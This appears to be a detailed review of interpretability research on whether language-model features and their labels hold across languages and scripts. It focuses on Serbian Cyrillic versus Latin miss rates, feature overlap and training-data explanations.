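A neuron chosen by its label responds to the concept better than a random neuron does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports that the match between labels and neuron activity, on a scale that combines precision and sensitivity, fell from 0.56 to zero when neurons were given other neurons' labels. The advantage was smaller for probes trained on several neurons at once, which scored 0.73 with 16 relevantly labelled neurons and 0.69 with 16 random ones. A user who has enough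 labelled examples to train a probe may therefore gain very little from choosing its input neurons by label.

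## Do models use the same features in every language?

A label written from English texts can hold for Hindi or Serbian only if the same feature fires when the model reads those languages. Language models share some features between languages, most clearly features for grammar and simple concepts in the middle layers. They also have features that fire mainly in one language or script. The amount of sharing depends heavily on the model, the layer and what a researcher counts as sharing. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with at most nine billion parameters.

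### Where languages meet inside a model

A common account divides a multilingual model into three stages. Early layers turn the words of any language into a shared representation, middle layers work on that representation, and late layers turn the result into words of the output language. Much of this account comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), in which Wendler and colleagues studied models trained mostly on English text. They applied the model's last step, which computes next-token scores, directly to activations from the middle layers. The scores tended to favor English words even when the prompt was in another language.

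One reading is that the model translates everything into English first. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, prefer a weaker reading, that the middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages. A technical objection is that the model's last step is meant for last-layer activations. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that applying it to activations from before the last few layers often gives large errors.

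Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, avoided much of this problem by copying activations from one run of a model into another. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to Chinese, so that the two runs had the same content but different languages. At one layer at a time, they copied the activation at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one and let the model continue. They then repeated this with an activation from a different sentence and with an average over many sentences. If either substitute works as well as the activation from the same sentence, the copied activation can't be supplying the sentence's content.

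In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying did almost nothing before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, copying from every kind of donor run began to switch the output to English, and a donor run with the wrong sentence worked as well as one with the right sentence. Content began to matter at layer 17. The clearest evidence is from multiple-choice reading questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying from the correct run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying from a different question never raised accuracy much above the 25% expected from guessing. When the correct run's target language was not English, the output usually switched only at layers 22 to 24.

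The order was the same in two other models. The English default, the content and the specific target language appeared at layers 18, 19 and 28 of Qwen3.5-9B, and at layers 13, 14 and 24 of Llama-3.1-8B (both have 32 layers). The last stage has the weakest support, because the copied activation seldom switched the output between closely related languages (at most 12% of cases for Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish and 8% for Ukrainian and Russian). The experiment changed only the last token's activation, so the layer numbers show when content reaches the position where the model starts its answer. Content may be present much earlier at other tokens.

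SAE features show a similar progression. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) sorted features of Llama 3.2 1B by how many of 15 languages they fired in. Features that fired in nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers, while those that fired in eight or fewer, including those limited to one, were mostly in the middle to late layers.

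The layer therefore matters when choosing a feature by its label. A label about content is probably more likely to apply in other languages if the feature comes from a middle layer. In a late layer, a feature that appears to represent a topic may partly represent one language's words for it.

### Grammar and simple concepts

Brinkmann and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of whether languages share features. They compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. They used sentences in those 23 languages with every word marked for properties such as number, gender and tense. For each property and language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, on activations from layer 16. They then estimated which SAE features most influenced each probe's output and compared the top 32 across languages.

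The overlap reached 50% for some properties, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. At 50%, two lists of 32 features share about 21. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Llama and Aya had similar overlaps for most properties, so sharing features across languages doesn't seem to require training on a balanced mix of languages.

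The researchers removed these features from the activations to check whether the probes relied on them. In Llama, removing every feature that appeared on at least two languages' lists lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

The SAEs may have made the sharing look greater than it is. Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on the Pile, which is mostly English, so the SAEs had few chances to learn a separate feature for Turkish plurals. An SAE without that feature has to represent a Turkish plural with features it learned from English. The researchers checked that the SAEs reconstructed other languages well, but an SAE could do so while reusing English features. They also found that some features with a large influence on a probe had much less influence on what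 the model wrote.

Anthropic found that its model Claude shares features for simple concepts, as well as grammar, across languages. When researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness fired. These led to a shared concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. The full study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), also describes experiments that replaced parts of the computation, for example changing "opposite" to "synonym" or "small" to "hot". According to a reader's review of the paper, the synonym change needed about four times the normal activation, and this was consistent across languages. That is better evidence of a shared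 feature than firing alone, because the feature also had a similar effect in each language.

English may not be necessary for this kind of sharing. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained with different proportions of English formed shared circuits, even when no language dominated the training data. (A cross-layer transcoder is related to the SAE, and its features can affect several later layers.)

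All of this evidence suggests that models share features across languages, but plurals and smallness are easy cases because every language has ways to express them and they occur constantly in ordinary text. A model has far fewer chances to learn that accounts of fraud in Hindi and in English involve the same concept, so a "deception" feature could be much less widely shared than a "plural" feature.

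### Features for one language or one script

Deng and colleagues looked for the opposite kind of feature in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used translations of the same sentences into ten languages and scored every feature $s$ for every language $L$ by

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L,$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's mean activation on language $L$ and $\gamma_s^L$ is the average of its means on the other nine. One feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B had a mean of 16.51 on Chinese and zero on English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its mean was 4.69 on Japanese and 2.49 on Korean, so its score for Chinese was about 15.4. "Chinese" would be a natural label for this feature, but a monitor for Chinese text that relied on it would probably raise some false alarms on Japanese, which uses many of the same characters.

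These features respond to context as well as individual words. When Deng and colleagues put a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature fired more strongly on the noun than when the noun stood alone, and the noun's own language feature fired less. Removing the top two features for a language also raised the model's prediction error much more in that language than in the others. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, however, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

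Andrylie and colleagues used a stricter definition of a language-specific feature. It had to fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts in one language, and its firing rate in every other language had to be less than half as high. Only 540 of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B qualified. The rest don't necessarily work in every language, because the definition also excludes features that fire rarely. The GPT-2 Olympic feature, for example, would have to fire about 800 times as often to qualify, whichever languages it fires in. The definition selects features for a language's grammar and common words and excludes most of the topic features that people want to use.

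Labels written from top-activating examples can also be too narrow here. Under the selection rule, a Korean feature should fire somewhere in nearly every Korean text. Two of the Korean features had examples about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and the researchers describe them as dedicated to such historical and cultural concepts, but few Korean texts can be about King Sejong. Across all the languages, a model using the labels recognised 64% of the cases in which the features fired.

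A change of script can matter as much as a change of language. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used software to rewrite Hindi, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters, keeping the words and their order the same. They compared the neurons and SAE features most associated with the original text to those most associated with the rewritten version, in two Llama and two Gemma models with one to nine billion parameters.

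They measured overlap as Brinkmann and colleagues did. The overlap between the original and rewritten text was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between rewritten text and English was close to zero. Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect, with overlaps often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. A model that couldn't read Hindi in Latin letters would also show a low overlap, so the team tested translation. The larger models translated the rewritten text fairly well, so they apparently understood both versions while using different language-associated features for each.

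Verma and colleagues describe the two sets of features as nearly disjoint, which is a little strong for their highest overlap scores. When two equally long lists have an overlap of 0.3, about 46% of each list is also on the other. The comparison also leaves out features that fire across many languages, because the selection method picks only those that strongly favour a few. An "Olympic athletes" feature that worked equally well in Hindi, English and Russian would not have been on either list. The study is therefore good evidence that features for "Hindi" depend on script, but much weaker evidence about features for topics. In addition, people who type Hindi in Latin letters may spell it differently from the transliteration software. Serbian allows a more natural comparison because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin, and Karne used it to measure overlap among all the features that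 fire.

### Can one language's activation replace another's?

A feature can activate in two languages without serving the same function in both. The usual measure of sharing, co-activation, only records whether the feature's strength is above zero in each language. A stricter test is to replace the feature's strength in one language with its strength in another and check whether the model's output stays the same. In a workshop paper, *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) applied both tests to five small models.

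Each model solved school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, the researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, and trained SAEs on the activations from its written solutions. The SAEs allowed exactly 128 features to fire at each token. To compare two solutions, the researchers matched tokens by their distance from the end of the reasoning.

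Let $r$ be the activation in one language, $S$ the set of features that fire in both, $f_i$ the strength of feature $i$ in the first language and $f_i'$ its strength in the second. Swapping the shared strengths changes the activation to

$$r' = r + \sum_{i \in S} (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i.$$

If a feature fires with strength 5 in English and 20 in Russian, it counts as shared, but the swap adds 15 times its direction $d_i$ to the English activation, which could change the next word. If the strengths were 5 and 5.1, the swap would change almost nothing. A swap that barely changes the output can also mean that the feature has little influence on the output in either language. And if a feature fires in English but not in Russian, it isn't in $S$, so this test can't detect the misses that would matter most for monitoring.

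Bogdanov and Huang also tried to increase sharing, by adding a term to the SAE's loss that rewards similar feature activations for the same problem in different languages. They counted this geometry-invariant SAE (GI-SAE) as better than an ordinary SAE at a layer if swapping changed the next-token probabilities less per shared feature.

| Model | Problems kept | Features shared, ordinary SAE | Features shared, GI-SAE | Layers where GI-SAE was better |
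|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 137 | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 151 | 11–62% | 16–67% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 202 | 13–51% | 24–69% | 14 of 14 |
| Phi-3-mini | 63 | 1–17% | 9–39% | 7 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 4–6% | 1–17% | 7 of 17 |

The ranges cover the layers tested in each model. In both Qwen models, sharing generally rose towards the later layers, which doesn't fit the simple view that late layers become language-specific. Sharing may have risen partly because the measurements concentrated on the end of each solution. The most consistently shared features fired on things like sentence-ending punctuation and the verb that introduces the answer, which solutions in every language have.

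Gemma's results show why a high overlap can mislead. With the ordinary SAE, swapping shared features changed the most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases in Gemma, depending on the layer, and in 9% to 18% of cases in Llama. The comparison is slightly biased against Gemma, because each swap replaced well over 100 features there and only five to eight in Llama. But Gemma also shared about 90% of its features between *different* problems, so most of the overlap probably has nothing to do with a problem's content. Making activations more alike didn't reliably make swaps less disruptive. The GI-SAE raised a standard measure of similarity between languages at nearly every layer of every model, yet in Gemma it made swaps more disruptive at all 16 layers.

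As controls, the researchers swapped in strengths from a different problem or shuffled the strengths among the shared features. These changes were more disruptive than the same-problem swap in 25 of 28 comparisons, which suggests that some shared features carry information about the particular problem.

Bogdanov and Huang found an overlap of 4% to 6% in Llama, while Brinkmann and colleagues found up to 50%, but the two studies counted very different things. Brinkmann and colleagues compared the 32 features that mattered most for one grammatical property, summed over whole sentences. Bogdanov and Huang compared all the features that fired at single tokens of separately written solutions. Fifty tokens from the end, a German solution may be in the middle of an addition and a Chinese one in the middle of restating the question, which would lower the overlap even in a model whose features were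 all shared. Bogdanov and Huang also used a smaller Llama model, with SAEs trained on only 0.8 million activations. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the chance that a particular labelled feature will carry over to another language.

### Why do some languages activate more features?

Overlap studies usually compare a handful of widely used languages, but *Inside Tiny Aya* covers 61. Farseen Shaikh, an independent researcher, wrote it with two teammates in Cohere Labs' open-science programme. It studies Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model that Cohere Labs built for more than 70 languages. The team trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 28 of 36 and ran it on about 1,000 sentences translated into each of the 61 languages.

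On average, 645 features fired for each Irish token, 398 for Welsh, 218 for Yoruba, 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. Without Irish and Welsh, the highest figure was still about 2.4 times the lowest.

Differences in tokenisation explain little of the overall variation in the number of features per token. If a tokeniser cuts Gujarati words into small pieces, each piece contains less information and may need fewer features. But across the 61 languages, the number of features per token correlated only weakly (−0.16) with how finely the tokeniser cut the text. Tokenisation does matter for particular comparisons. When features are counted per character, Gujarati rises from last place to the middle with about 74, while European languages such as French and German tend to have around 30. Irish stays high at about 223.

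The SAE itself could account for some of the difference. Its training rule, BatchTopK, kept an average of 64 features per token across a batch of text, but the number could vary by token. If one language tends to produce larger activations, more of its features would be kept. The released SAE used fixed thresholds that let about 140 features fire on average, so many of the extra features may be weak ones near the threshold. The training data may also matter. An SAE trained on little varied Irish text might represent an Irish token with many loosely related features because it never learned a few suitable ones. The team balanced the amount of training text across languages, but its variety and quality may still have differed.

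Whatever the cause, the difference affects how a feature works as a monitor. Averaged over the dictionary, a feature fires on 3.9% of Irish tokens, 0.9% of English tokens and 0.5% of Gujarati tokens. If the content is comparable, a monitor that flags any activation will on average raise several times as many flags in Irish as in Gujarati. Some of the Irish flags may be false alarms, and the monitor may miss some instances of the concept in Gujarati, but the averages can't distinguish these errors from correct results. Doing so requires texts in each language that are known to contain the labelled concept.

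The same analysis classed about 76% of the features as universal because they fired across many scripts, and only 1.4% as specific to one language. This is encouraging for a layer more than three-quarters of the way through the model. But a feature can fire across many scripts without responding to the same concept in each, and the loose thresholds probably put some weak, unselective features in the universal group. The language-specific count was also sensitive to method. When the team corrected for how many features fire in each language, the count fell from 941 to 226, and the number attributed to Irish fell from 752 to 93.

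The SAE's training data contained no Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa or Zulu, although Tiny Aya's developers made one version of the model specifically for Africa and West Asia. A feature from this SAE might still fire on Zulu text, but neither its training nor the examples behind its label give any reason to expect it to fire on text that matches the label.

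## Do labels hold when the language or script changes?

A feature with a sensible label can activate on a sentence in English and Russian but not on the same sentence in Serbian. In a preprint that is the most direct test of labels across languages so far, Karne found that this happened in 21% to 30% of cases in Gemma-3-27B, depending on the layer. The same features failed to activate on reworded English sentences in only 7% to 15% of cases. The Serbian result is a concern for anyone who relies on labels outside English, but the study's design probably exaggerates the contrast with English, and in a hand check many of the missed sentences didn't contain the labelled concept.

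### Why Serbian separates script from meaning

Translating a text from English to Hindi changes the script, vocabulary and grammar together, and may also shift the meaning slightly. If a feature then stops firing, any of these changes could be responsible. Serbian makes it possible to change the script alone, because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Every Cyrillic letter has one Latin equivalent, so a program can convert a sentence without changing any of its words. For example, "skier" is скијаш in Cyrillic and skijaš in Latin. A feature that responds to the meaning "skier" should fire on both versions. The model still receives quite different input, because its tokeniser splits the two versions into different tokens.

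Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of sentences with professional translations in many languages. About a third came from news articles, a third from textbooks and a third from travel guides. The English, Russian and Cyrillic Serbian versions came from FLORES+, and a program converted the Serbian into Latin letters. Russian and Cyrillic Serbian use nearly the same alphabet, so comparing them changes the language but mostly keeps the script.

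Each of the four variants has an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated partner, which makes 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded the English sentences and translated the rewordings into Serbian and Russian. A sentence-similarity model then filtered out paraphrases that differed too much from the original. The unrelated partner is a different FLORES+ sentence in the same language and script, within three words of the original's length.

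Two native speakers per language checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and sounded natural, and corrected those that didn't. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases without changes, 91% of the Russian ones and 71% of the Serbian ones. Most corrections were small, with a median of one to three words. The main Serbian results use the professional translations, so the rougher machine-written Serbian matters less.

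### How much do the active features overlap?

At each of the model's 62 layers, Karne recorded which SAE features fired at the last token of each text. The usual way to compare two such sets of features, $A$ and $B$, is the Jaccard overlap:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose two texts each activate 22 features, 12 of which are the same. Together they activate $22 + 22 - 12 = 32$ distinct features, so their Jaccard overlap is $12/32 = 0.375$. Jaccard scores can therefore look low even when two texts share more than half of their features.

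| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Shared features if each text activates 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | About 19 |
| Wording | English original and paraphrase | 0.66 | About 17 |
| Language | Cyrillic Serbian and Russian | 0.50 | About 15 |
| Everything except meaning | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | About 12 |
| Everything, including meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | About 5 |

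The last two rows contain the main result. The feature sets of an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it overlap about three times as much as those of unrelated sentences, even though the two versions have no script, language or wording in common. The paper's abstract makes the difference look bigger by comparing the highest overlap at any layer, 0.57, with the average for unrelated sentences. Comparing the two averages is fairer and still supports the conclusion that many features respond to something the two languages have in common. The overlap is highest in the lower-middle layers and falls towards the output.

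Changing the script had the smallest effect, but the table measures script in Serbian and wording in English. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, had already compared script changes and rewording in a smaller experiment with 30 sets of sentences and five Gemma models. Rewording again had the larger effect, but only slightly. The same Serbian sentence in two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, while paraphrases within one language and script averaged about 0.54. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the 270-million-parameter model to 0.65 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

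In the larger study, the overall pattern held with a dictionary 16 times as wide, with a looser limit on how many features fire, and in smaller Gemma models. It also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, although the overlap between the Serbian scripts averaged only 0.48 there.

An overlap of 0.39 between sets of equal size means that about 44% of the features that fire on an English sentence do not fire on the reworded Russian one. Karne's test of labels excludes those features.

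### How often does a labelled feature go silent?

The label test covers layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, for which Neuronpedia had labels. For each sentence, Karne selected the features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Those texts share only their meaning, so a feature that fires on both is probably responding to content. Karne then kept only the features with content labels, because a feature labelled "Cyrillic characters" should behave differently in the two Serbian scripts.

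What remained was a pool $P$ of pairs, each consisting of a feature $i$ and a sentence $s$. If $s_v$ is version $v$ of the sentence and $f_i$ is the strength with which the feature fires, the miss rate for that version is

$$\text{miss rate}(v) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i, s) \text{ in } P \text{ with } f_i(s_v) = 0}{\text{number of pairs in } P}.$$

For example, feature 4327 ("Olympic athletes") and the sentence about the Polish skier add one miss to the Cyrillic count but none to the Latin count, because the feature did fire on the Latin version. The pool contained between 1,072 and 2,236 pairs per layer with Claude Sonnet's labels, which gave these miss rates:

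| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Serbian average | Cyrillic ÷ Latin (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 21.0% | 1.02 (0.91–1.12) |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 21.5% | 1.11 (1.01–1.20) |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 24.1% | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 30.1% | 1.35 (1.23–1.48) |

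The Serbian miss rate is up to four times the rate within English, according to the paper's abstract. That figure comes from layer 53, where the miss rate is 30.1% for Serbian and 7.3% for English. The Serbian rate is only about twice the Russian rate at the same layer, and at layer 16 it is 1.4 times the English rate. The ratio of Serbian to English grows between layers 16 and 53 mainly because the English rate halves, while the Serbian rate rises by a factor of 1.4. In percentage points, the gap grows from about 6 to 23.

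The choice of labelling model made little difference to the pattern. With Gemini's labels, the Serbian average at layer 53 was about 26%, or 3.3 times the English rate. This agreement provides limited reassurance, because both models labelled the same features and a label only determines whether a feature stays in the pool.

Serbian Cyrillic had no real disadvantage at layer 16, but at layer 53 its miss rate was nine points higher than that of Serbian Latin. Rewording the Serbian changed its miss rates by only about one to three points, so the choice of translation doesn't seem to explain the gap. With the layers combined, Cyrillic did worse in every topic group, by a factor of 1.14 to 1.23, so no single subject explains it either. But individual features can fail in Latin instead. One labelled "diseases and conditions" fired on a sentence about infectious diseases in English, Russian and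 Cyrillic Serbian but not in Latin Serbian.

The intervals in the table come from resampling the features, but all the features share the same 300 sentences, so the intervals don't account for variation between sentences. In a separate comparison of accepted and corrected Serbian paraphrases, Karne found differences that looked reliable when features were resampled but could have been zero when sentences were resampled. The ratio of 1.11 at layer 31 is therefore weak evidence of a script effect, since its interval barely excludes 1, but the ratio of 1.35 at layer 53 is much stronger evidence.

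Features that respond to content should rarely fire on unrelated sentences. At layer 53, the features in the pool fired on only about 5% of them, but at layer 16 they fired on 22% to 23%. Features that fire this widely may fire on the Serbian version without responding to its content, so the early-layer results are less informative about content labels.

Karne repeated the label test on two smaller Gemma models, using Gemini's labels:

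| Model and layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian average | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, layer 22 | 5.9% | 14.1% | 53.8% | 1.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 41 | 10.0% | 13.6% | 32.6% | 1.33 |

These are the deepest layers tested in each model. The one-billion-parameter model missed Serbian about nine times as often as English, so a small model's labels may be especially unreliable in other languages. The estimate is rough, with an interval of 43% to 67% for the Serbian rate. The replications are also the author's own and cover only one family of models. The Llama experiment measured only feature overlap, so it is not evidence about labels.

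### Does the missed sentence contain the labelled concept?

The miss-rate formula counts a miss whenever a feature fires on the English and Russian anchor texts but not on the version under test, whether or not the sentence fits the label. Removing the filter on labels changed the miss rates little at layer 31, from 20.4% to 20.5% for Latin and from 22.6% to 22.9% for Cyrillic. The rates therefore measure how consistently features fire across languages. Treating them as label failures also requires assuming that the labelled concept is in the sentence.

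In a sample of Serbian misses, the concept named in the feature's label was often absent from the missed sentence. Karne inspected 60 misses, 15 from each layer and divided about equally between the two scripts. The label at least partly described the feature's top-activating examples in 92% of cases. But the labelled concept was clearly present in only 25 of the 60 missed sentences and partly present in another 10, a total of 58% (95% interval 46% to 70%).

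The paper's examples include both situations. A feature labelled "musical instruments" did not fire on a Cyrillic Serbian sentence about how to move a violin-type bow, which looks like a real failure to detect the concept. A feature labelled "emergency preparedness" did not fire on a Cyrillic sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, and one labelled "news and politics" did not fire on a Latin-script sentence about suspected bird flu. It is hard to say that either of these two should have fired. If the concept is absent, the label implies that the feature should not fire in Serbian, and the unexpected result is that it fired in English and Russian.

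Both situations make the label less reliable, but they need different fixes. If the musical-instruments feature fires only in some languages, its label needs a warning about that limit. If the emergency-preparedness feature responds to something broader, such as tense official situations, its label needs rewriting, and a better label might predict the feature's behaviour in Serbian quite well.

It would be wrong to correct the miss rate by simply multiplying 30% by 0.58. That gives the share of all pairs that are misses with the concept present, not the share of concept-containing sentences that a feature misses. Let $m$ be the original miss rate, $c_m$ the share of misses in which the concept is present and $c_h$ the same share among hits. The corrected rate is

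$$\frac{m\,c_m}{m\,c_m + (1 - m)\,c_h}.$$

The hand check covered only misses, so $c_h$, the share of hits in which the concept is present, is unknown. With $m = 0.30$ and $c_m = 0.58$, the corrected failure rate is 30% if $c_h$ is also 0.58, 22% if it is 0.90, and 20% if it is 1. The failure rate is therefore likely to remain substantial after correction. The English rate would need the same correction, but nobody has inspected the English misses.

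The check was small, and its only annotator was the paper's author, who could see which layer and script each miss came from. Annotators could also disagree about whether a sentence about a levee overflowing contains "damage". The finding that many missed sentences don't fit their labels seems safe, but the 58% figure could change considerably with different annotators.

### How the choice of features favours English and Russian

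Karne calls the selection conservative because every feature in the test has already carried over from English to Russian. That is fair for the Serbian miss rate by itself, since a feature chosen only because its label looks right in English, and never checked in a second language, would probably do worse in Serbian. But the selection also biases the comparison between languages.

Suppose that a feature has an 80% chance of being able to recognise a particular sentence's content in any given language, independently of the others. Where it can, it fires on 90% of wordings. This hypothetical feature is equally good in English, Russian and Serbian. A sentence enters the test only if the feature has already fired on it in English and Russian, so the feature can evidently recognise the content in those languages. Its miss rate on a new English wording is then 10%. Nobody has checked it in Serbian,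 where its miss rate is

$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28.$$

Serbian looks nearly three times as bad as English, even though the feature responds the same way to all three languages. The real features may well be worse in Serbian, but part of the measured gap would exist even if they weren't. Selecting features on Serbian and Russian and then testing them on English would show how large that part is.

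The comparison between the two Serbian scripts mostly avoids this problem. The selection used neither script, and for each one it included a language with a similar alphabet. The Cyrillic-to-Latin ratio is therefore the better-controlled result, although it is much smaller than the headline fourfold figure.

English and Russian can also be compared fairly directly, because each contributed one version to the selection. The higher Russian miss rate suggests that features are more sensitive to wording in Russian. However, the Russian original came from a professional translator and the paraphrase from Claude, so the two may differ in more ways than an English sentence and its paraphrase do.

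### What a reading of the last token can miss

The test checks only the final position of each FLORES+ sentence, usually a full stop, so it can miss a feature that responds to a concept mid-sentence and is inactive by the end. If feature 4327 fired on the Cyrillic word for "skier" and then stopped, the test would count a miss, but a monitor checking every token would detect it. A label that correctly describes the tokens on which a feature fires most strongly may also poorly predict whether the feature is active at a full stop.

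Karne used the last token because neither alternative cleanly separated related texts from unrelated ones in the overlap experiment. Averaging over the tokens gave erratic results from layer to layer, and taking the maximum pushed all the overlaps close to 1. That is a good reason to use the last token when comparing whole sets of features, but a test of individual labels could simply record whether a feature fires anywhere in the sentence. Without such a test, the reported miss rates are only a rough guide to what a token-by-token monitor would miss.

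The test also counts all misses the same way. Some features may have fallen just short of their thresholds in Serbian, while others may not have responded at all. A slightly lower threshold would recover the first group, but would probably also produce more false alarms.

Karne suggests that a more general feature might fire when a specific one fails, perhaps because the model is less certain about rarer kinds of text. For example, the Serbian skier might activate a feature for athletes instead of the one for *Olympic* athletes. The model would then still represent most of the content, but someone monitoring only feature 4327 would miss it.

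### Is scarce training data the cause?

Karne's preferred explanation is that features work best on the kinds of text that the model saw most often in training. The evidence is a match between two rankings. English accounts for about 40% to 45% of pages in recent snapshots of Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, while Russian accounts for 6% to 7% and Serbian for 0.2% to 0.27%. A 2016 estimate from Serbia's internet domain registry divides Serbian usage about 70 to 30 between Latin and Cyrillic. Applying that split to the Serbian pages gives the following comparison:

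| Version | Estimated share of web pages | Gemma tokens per word | Miss rate, average of four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40–45% | 1.24 | 10.1% |
| Russian | 6–7% | 1.88 | 15.3% |
| Serbian, Latin | 0.14–0.19% | 1.98 | 22.2% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 0.06–0.08% | 2.26 | 26.1% |

The miss rate rises as the share of web pages falls, as the explanation predicts. But four versions in the predicted order are only weak evidence, particularly because the selection process already favours English and Russian. Common Crawl is also only a proxy for Gemma's training mix.

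Another possible explanation is that features do worse on rarer text because the tokeniser breaks it into smaller pieces. The number of tokens per word, shown in the table's third column, rises with the miss rate. The two explanations overlap, since a tokeniser's vocabulary usually has more whole words for common kinds of text, but they suggest different fixes. If the vocabulary is the main problem, adding Serbian training text without changing the tokeniser may not help much.

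Karne checked for a tokenisation effect by comparing the extra tokens in each Cyrillic sentence with the feature overlap between its versions in the two scripts. The correlation was −0.17, so the extra tokens accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap. This makes it unlikely that a few badly split sentences produced the pattern, but it doesn't rule out a disadvantage that affects nearly every Cyrillic sentence, because a correlation across sentences can't detect a difference they all share. The check also used the overlap between feature sets, not the miss rates of labelled features.

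Results from other tasks support both explanations to some extent. In *Synthetic Dataset Creation and Fine-Tuning of Transformer Models for Question Answering* (2024), every model did better with Serbian questions in Latin script than in Cyrillic. The Serbian model BERTić had the largest difference, about 18% in exact answers, which the paper attributes to its small vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The other models had larger vocabularies and had also seen Russian text, from which they would have learned more Cyrillic tokens.

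Serbian alone can't show whether models do better with the more common script or with Latin letters, but Turkic languages can help. *TUMLU* (2025), a language-understanding benchmark, reports that three models did better on Kazakh questions in Cyrillic than in Latin script. One large web collection has about 1.8 billion words of Cyrillic Kazakh and none in Latin script. The results were less predictable in Uzbek, for which the same collection has 617 million words in Latin script and 492 million in Cyrillic. The same three models did better on Uyghur questions in Arabic script, which nearly all Uyghur text uses. This is decent evidence that the amount of text matters and that Latin script has no general advantage. Llama 3.1 70B is an exception, scoring 41% on Uyghur questions in Latin script and 28% in Arabic script. None of these experiments examined features.

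It is also unclear how much Serbian a model sees in each script. The earlier Karne paper described the two scripts as used almost equally in everyday life, in which case a difference in training data would not explain the Cyrillic gap well. The later estimate of 70 to 30 fits that explanation better, though it is ten years old. The true imbalance may be larger because Croatian, which uses Latin letters, is very similar to Serbian. *CLASSLA-Stanza* (2023), a paper on software for South Slavic languages, describes adding Croatian examples to the training data for a Serbian grammar tagger. A language model could likewise learn a lot about Latin-script Serbian from Croatian pages. Russian text may also help somewhat with Cyrillic Serbian, but Russian is less similar to Serbian than Croatian is.

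Even if scarce training data is the cause, it could have affected either the model or the SAE. McDougall and colleagues trained the SAEs for the pretrained Gemma models on text from the same distribution as Gemma's own pretraining data, so Serbian was presumably rare in both stages. The model may represent the Polish skier less clearly in Cyrillic, or it may represent him well while the SAE has learned encoder weights that suit English. Training a new SAE on more Serbian text, with the model unchanged, would help distinguish these possibilities. If the misses largely disappeared, the original SAE was the problem.

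Rarity alone does not explain why the script gap grows with depth, since Serbian Cyrillic is equally rare at every layer. Karne speculates that deeper layers specialise in the forms of text the model has seen most. Another possibility is that the late layers are preparing the next word. The experiments on copying activations between languages indicated that a model selects its output language late in processing. A late feature that appears to represent a topic may therefore partly represent the words likely to follow in one script, and would then be less likely to fire in another.

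### Would safety concepts and more distant languages be different?

The test sentences are mainly about ordinary subjects, with 30% about travel and 26% about science and technology. Many of the labels name topics that a single word can reveal, such as "airport" or "mice", but a single word seldom reveals deception. We therefore can't reliably estimate how often a "deception" feature would miss Serbian cases from the fact that a topic feature misses 30% of them.

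Serbian is also fairly closely related to Russian, which was used to choose the features. The features could miss much more often in a language such as Yoruba, which is distant from Russian and English and has little text online. Chinese would be a better test of the training-data explanation, because it is unrelated to English and Russian but has far more text than Serbian. If the amount of text is what matters, features chosen in English and Russian should miss less often in Chinese than in Serbian.

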